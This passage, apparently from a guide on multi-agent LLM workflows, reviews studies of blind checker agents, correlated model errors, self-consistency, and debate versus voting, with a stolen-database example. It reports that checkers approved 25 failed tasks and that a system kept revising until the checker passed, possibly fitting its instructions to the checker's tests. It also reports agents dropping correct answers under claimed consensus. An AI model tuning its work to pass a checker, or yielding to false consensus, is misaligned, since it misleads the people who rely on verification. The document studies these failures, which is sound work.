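*OPENSKILL*, a system by Yan, Song and colleagues (2026; a different Song), applies the idea to a wider range of work, from office tasks to cybersecurity. It writes reusable instructions for an agent and tests them without access to the official answers. The checker is a new session that can open the first session's output files but not its conversation, reasoning or code. The checker works out expected values from the task's inputs and documented rules, or takes them from outside references, and writes tests that compare the files with those values.

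Yan and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with hidden official tests on 84 tasks. Their published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Checker's verdict | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 33 | 25 |
| Fail | 8 | 18 |

Overall, 49% of the tasks succeeded, compared with 57% of those the checker passed and 31% of those it failed, so a pass was only slightly reassuring. The system also kept revising its work until the checker passed it or the attempts ran out, which makes a pass weaker evidence than one from a single test.

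The 25 wrongly approved tasks weren't all serious failures. Twelve passed 81% of the official tests on average, but the scoring required every test to pass. In another 11, the output typically had the right form but some wrong content, such as a valid data file with incorrect numbers. In the last two, the checker lacked the chemistry or programming knowledge to write a meaningful test.

This kind of checking takes a lot of computing. Writing and testing the instructions took about 727,000 tokens and 29 minutes per task, although Yan and colleagues don't say how much of that was for the checker. More rounds of correction didn't always help. On a set of social reasoning tasks, scores peaked at 82.7% with up to three rounds and fell to 78.0% with up to ten, perhaps because the system was fitting its instructions to the checker's tests.

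Other designs hide only part of the earlier work. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) includes a prompt called "Blind Re-Derive" that shows a second agent the claimed answer to a mathematics problem but not the reasoning behind it. The agent must solve the problem from scratch and then compare the answers. A bare verdict had little effect on the agents that judged Taiwanese recalls, which supports this approach, but in the compliance task a bare label halved the number of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected. Showing the agent the claimed answer is also an unnecessary risk, because a program can compare the two answers afterwards.

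In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for theoretical physics, one kind of verifier receives a single result and the earlier results it depends on. It restates the result in its own words and tries to derive it a different way with its own tools. This can expose a bad step, but any error in the earlier results carries over into the new derivation. A second verifier therefore works back from the final answer to the original problem.

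### The question both agents share

*Grading the Graders* (2026) uses the term "silver ground truth" for a recalculation that "certifies the computation rather than the answer". If the first agent worked on the wrong question, a second agent working on the same question can repeat the mistake without seeing the first answer.

Suppose a coordinating agent in the stolen database case gives the second agent this task: "Use the personnel file and door-badge logs to establish how the employee copied the database." Like the report headed "insider threat", the task passes on the accusation, and it also limits the evidence the second agent will read.

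A simple calculation shows how this limits the value of agreement. Suppose one task description in ten points to the wrong suspect, and agents follow any description correctly 80% of the time. Assume also that a wrong description never leads to the right answer and that two agents never make the same mistake by chance. One agent is then wrong with probability

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

If two agents agree, both must have followed the description correctly, so the chance that they are wrong is the chance that the description was wrong, which is 10%. Agreement from more agents doesn't lower it. In practice, models also share some mistakes, so the chance would be higher.

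The question therefore needs its own check. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of problems based on theoretical physics research, uses blind solving partly for this purpose. A solver sees only the problem statement, and reviewers then compare its attempt with the reference solution. If the two disagree, the reviewers consider that the solver may have made a mistake, the wording may be ambiguous or the reference may be wrong. If they change the wording, someone must solve the problem blind again.

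Agrawal and colleagues used a similar step when they altered existing problems to make new ones. Two models solved each new problem without seeing the original or the intended answer, and either could reject it as badly posed. An agent in a chain should also be able to reject the question it is given, because otherwise it has to answer a loaded question as if it were fair.

These precautions catch unclear or unanswerable questions more easily than clear but misleading ones. "How did the employee copy the database?" has an obvious meaning, and two agents may well give it the same plausible answer. An agent re-deriving the answer needs a neutral question, like the rewritten tickets in the Volvo system, along with the original incident log and permission to search for its own evidence.

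Repeating a whole investigation this way could double the work. Repeating only the first step, where the framing enters, would take less. A second agent could read the original log and write down the question it would investigate and the records it would request. If it lists the network address behind the login and the first agent has requested only personnel records, the developer can see the difference before either agent has accused anyone.

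## Separate answers compared with group discussion

A developer who has several agents work on a question must decide whether to let them discuss it before they answer, and how much to trust an answer they agree on. Both decisions depend on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### How many opinions five models provide

The correlation between two models' errors, written ρ, is 0 if one model's failure on a question is no guide to whether the other fails, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging divides it only by

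effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of models in a group is the number of independent opinions that would be just as useful. For five models whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.6, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. More models would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted for about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and about 29 of those labels were wrong. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never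 all agree on a wrong label.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the best model wasn't always the same one, so a developer who didn't know which to pick might still prefer the vote. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of the 100 people, and a third of the items came from those that divided people most, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

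An average correlation can also hide how often every model fails at once. Suppose two groups of three models each answer four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Nobody |
| 2 | First model | Second and third |
| 3 | Second model | First and third |
| 4 | Third model | First and second |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, so the formula gives three as the number of independent opinions. But a majority vote gets three questions right in group A and only one in group B.

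In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for questions that no vote can get right, like the first one in group A. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Calculations from the pairwise correlations had predicted just over 2%. With so few problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and any problem with a wrong answer key would count as a failure for all 67 models.

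Even when some model is right, it can be hard to tell which one. In a test with 15 models, the best model alone scored 92.3%, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose. It picked the best overall model every time, so the score was no higher than using that model alone.

### Mistakes that models share

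Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

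These rates can't go into the formula as ρ, because they leave out how often two models fail together. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. Still, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded other models tended to overestimate weaker ones, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. A review by a different model could fail in the same way.

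Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families solves the problem. They measured false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The study used two kinds of simple classifier to read the judgments of 15 open models from their internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

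The formula shows why lowering the correlation may achieve little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, false agreement falls to 6.8%. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

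Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. A developer asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In the stolen database case, a developer could ask in one session whether the employee was using her account, and in another whether somebody else was. Two models that answer yes both times are probably following the wording of the question. But the check can't detect the error if both models consistently name the wrong person.

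### Agreement across repeated runs

A developer can also ask one model the same question many times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 answers per question in each run. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

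Agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time when agreement was strong. Both models are old, but a smaller check on newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

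Agents that search for evidence can agree because they keep finding the same pages. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether an agent's internal states showed that it had settled on an approach early. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions. When the internal states at the fourth step were similar across runs, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35). The similarity of the documents the agent had found predicted variation in length better (−0.63), and the internal states did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the documents' text.

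The agent's internal states were about as similar on 21 questions it usually got wrong as on 62 it usually got right, so similar states didn't mean that the answers were right. On the 21, it mostly gave the same answer each time. The split between right and wrong appears to rely on a strict text match, which put the agent's accuracy at 70%. A corrected match put it at 92%, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right.

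Mehta and Datta also told the agent partway through to commit to a strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less than when they added neutral text of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate. Compared with the unmodified agent, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance. They use "premature commitment" to mean settling early in a way that prevents useful revision. They measured consistency, which is only part of that problem, and never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have led it to revise.

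### Debate and voting

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, they usually vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a small model with a vote on the copies' first answers. The next table gives the average percentage correct on seven sets of questions, for debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

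| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

For Qwen, the vote's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. Debate therefore wasn't always harmful, but it added little or nothing to the vote and took more compute.

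Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that works like an urn of balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It hears from another agent with the same belief and adds a ball for whatever that agent answers. With probability 60%, the answer is right and the belief rises to 4 in 6, or 67%. Otherwise it falls to 3 in 6, or 50%. The average is still

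0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

Discussion moves individual beliefs up and down but doesn't raise their average. It probably also makes the agents more alike, so the final vote combines fewer independent opinions. The results fit this account, since the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed between rounds and Qwen's vote after five rounds was about as accurate as a single agent.

The urn model assumes that agents only count answers, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. The model therefore can't prove that arguments don't help. In another test, the researchers froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, and Qwen's score after five rounds rose to 83%. This method requires already knowing the answers, but the result shows that the right answer often came up in a debate and didn't become the final answer.

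### Giving in to other agents

Agents may abandon right answers partly because the prompt shows which answer is their own and which is another agent's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, recorded what agents did after disagreeing with another copy of the same model. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the other agent's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. When the prompt no longer showed which answer was its own, the figures were 51% and 49%. Labels showing whose answer was whose made agents favour the other agent's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

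Hiding the labels prevented more bad switches than good ones. With the same model and questions, agents that had been right switched to a wrong answer 64% less often, while agents that had been wrong switched to a right answer 15% less often. Developers who want to keep group discussion can easily make this change.

An apparent consensus can be harder to resist. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently by itself. The test added prewritten arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, along with a statement that all three agreed. Llama then gave the wrong answer 76% of the time.

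The statement of agreement accounted for most of the changed answers. When the researchers removed it along with the models' names, the same arguments changed 36% of the answers. When they put back only a statement that all three perspectives agreed, the figure rose to 81%. The way the arguments were delivered also affected how many answers changed.

| How the other models' answers arrived | Wrong after three wrong answers | Wrong after two wrong answers and one right |
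|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 76% | 5% |
| As the model's own earlier messages | 98% | 25% |
| As the result of a tool | 98% | 44% |

One correct dissenter helped substantially in every case. Most of the benefit remained when the dissenter named the right answer without giving reasons. In the Taiwanese recall chains, by contrast, a verdict without reasons had little influence. The difference may come from the model's size or from the prompt, which ended mid-sentence so that Llama had to name an answer without reasoning first.

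The experiment used only questions that Llama already got right, so it couldn't show how often other models' answers would have corrected a mistake. The dissenter was also always right, and an appointed critic wouldn't always be. If agents record separate answers first, any dissent is an agent's own answer rather than an assigned role, and the others can't talk a lone dissenter out of it before it's recorded.

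This kind of conformity probably doesn't come mainly from the later stages of training, when developers use human ratings to make models more agreeable and helpful, though many people blame those stages. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested four model families before and after that training, and the earlier versions conformed at least as often as the later ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Discussion can also raise confidence without making the final answers reliable. In Pokharel and Dantu's diagnosis experiment, confidence in the correct disease rose more than 10 points above its highest starting figure in 77% of Llama's discussions, 23% of Qwen's and 27% of gpt-oss's. Yet Llama's groups ended with the right diagnosis 43% of the time, compared with 57% for the other two. The measure covered only the correct disease, so it would have missed rising confidence in a wrong one.

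### When agents hold different evidence

The strongest argument for group discussion is that agents may know different things. In the debate experiments, every agent had the same information, which is the condition where discussion helps least.

Suppose an insider and an outsider are at first equally likely to have taken the database, and three agents each have one file. The first learns that the employee had complained about her pay, and the second that she often used the database. Each finding is twice as likely if she was responsible. The third learns that the login came from abroad, which is ten times as likely if an outsider was responsible. Two agents blame the employee and one blames an outsider, so a majority vote blames the employee. But if the findings are independent, together they favour an outsider by

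10 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.5 to 1.

The agents could discover this by talking if they share their findings and not just their verdicts. A developer could get the same result by giving all three files to every agent and asking for separate answers. Discussion has a clearer advantage when the files are too long for one agent to read, or when an agent learns what to look for from another's findings. An agent with access to the employee's inbox may have no reason to search for a phishing email until another agent reports the foreign login.

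None of these studies tested agents with different evidence. Choi and colleagues came closest by giving copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of about five questions. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, debate scored 80.3% and the vote scored 93.7%. The roles changed the agents' instructions but gave them no new facts, so this is weak support for discussion.

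A developer who wants both benefits could have each agent write its answer and evidence before it sees the others' work. The agents could then exchange evidence, with the verdicts and names removed, and answer again. If an agent changes its answer, the developer can check which new finding it relied on. If it cites none, its first answer is probably the better one to count.
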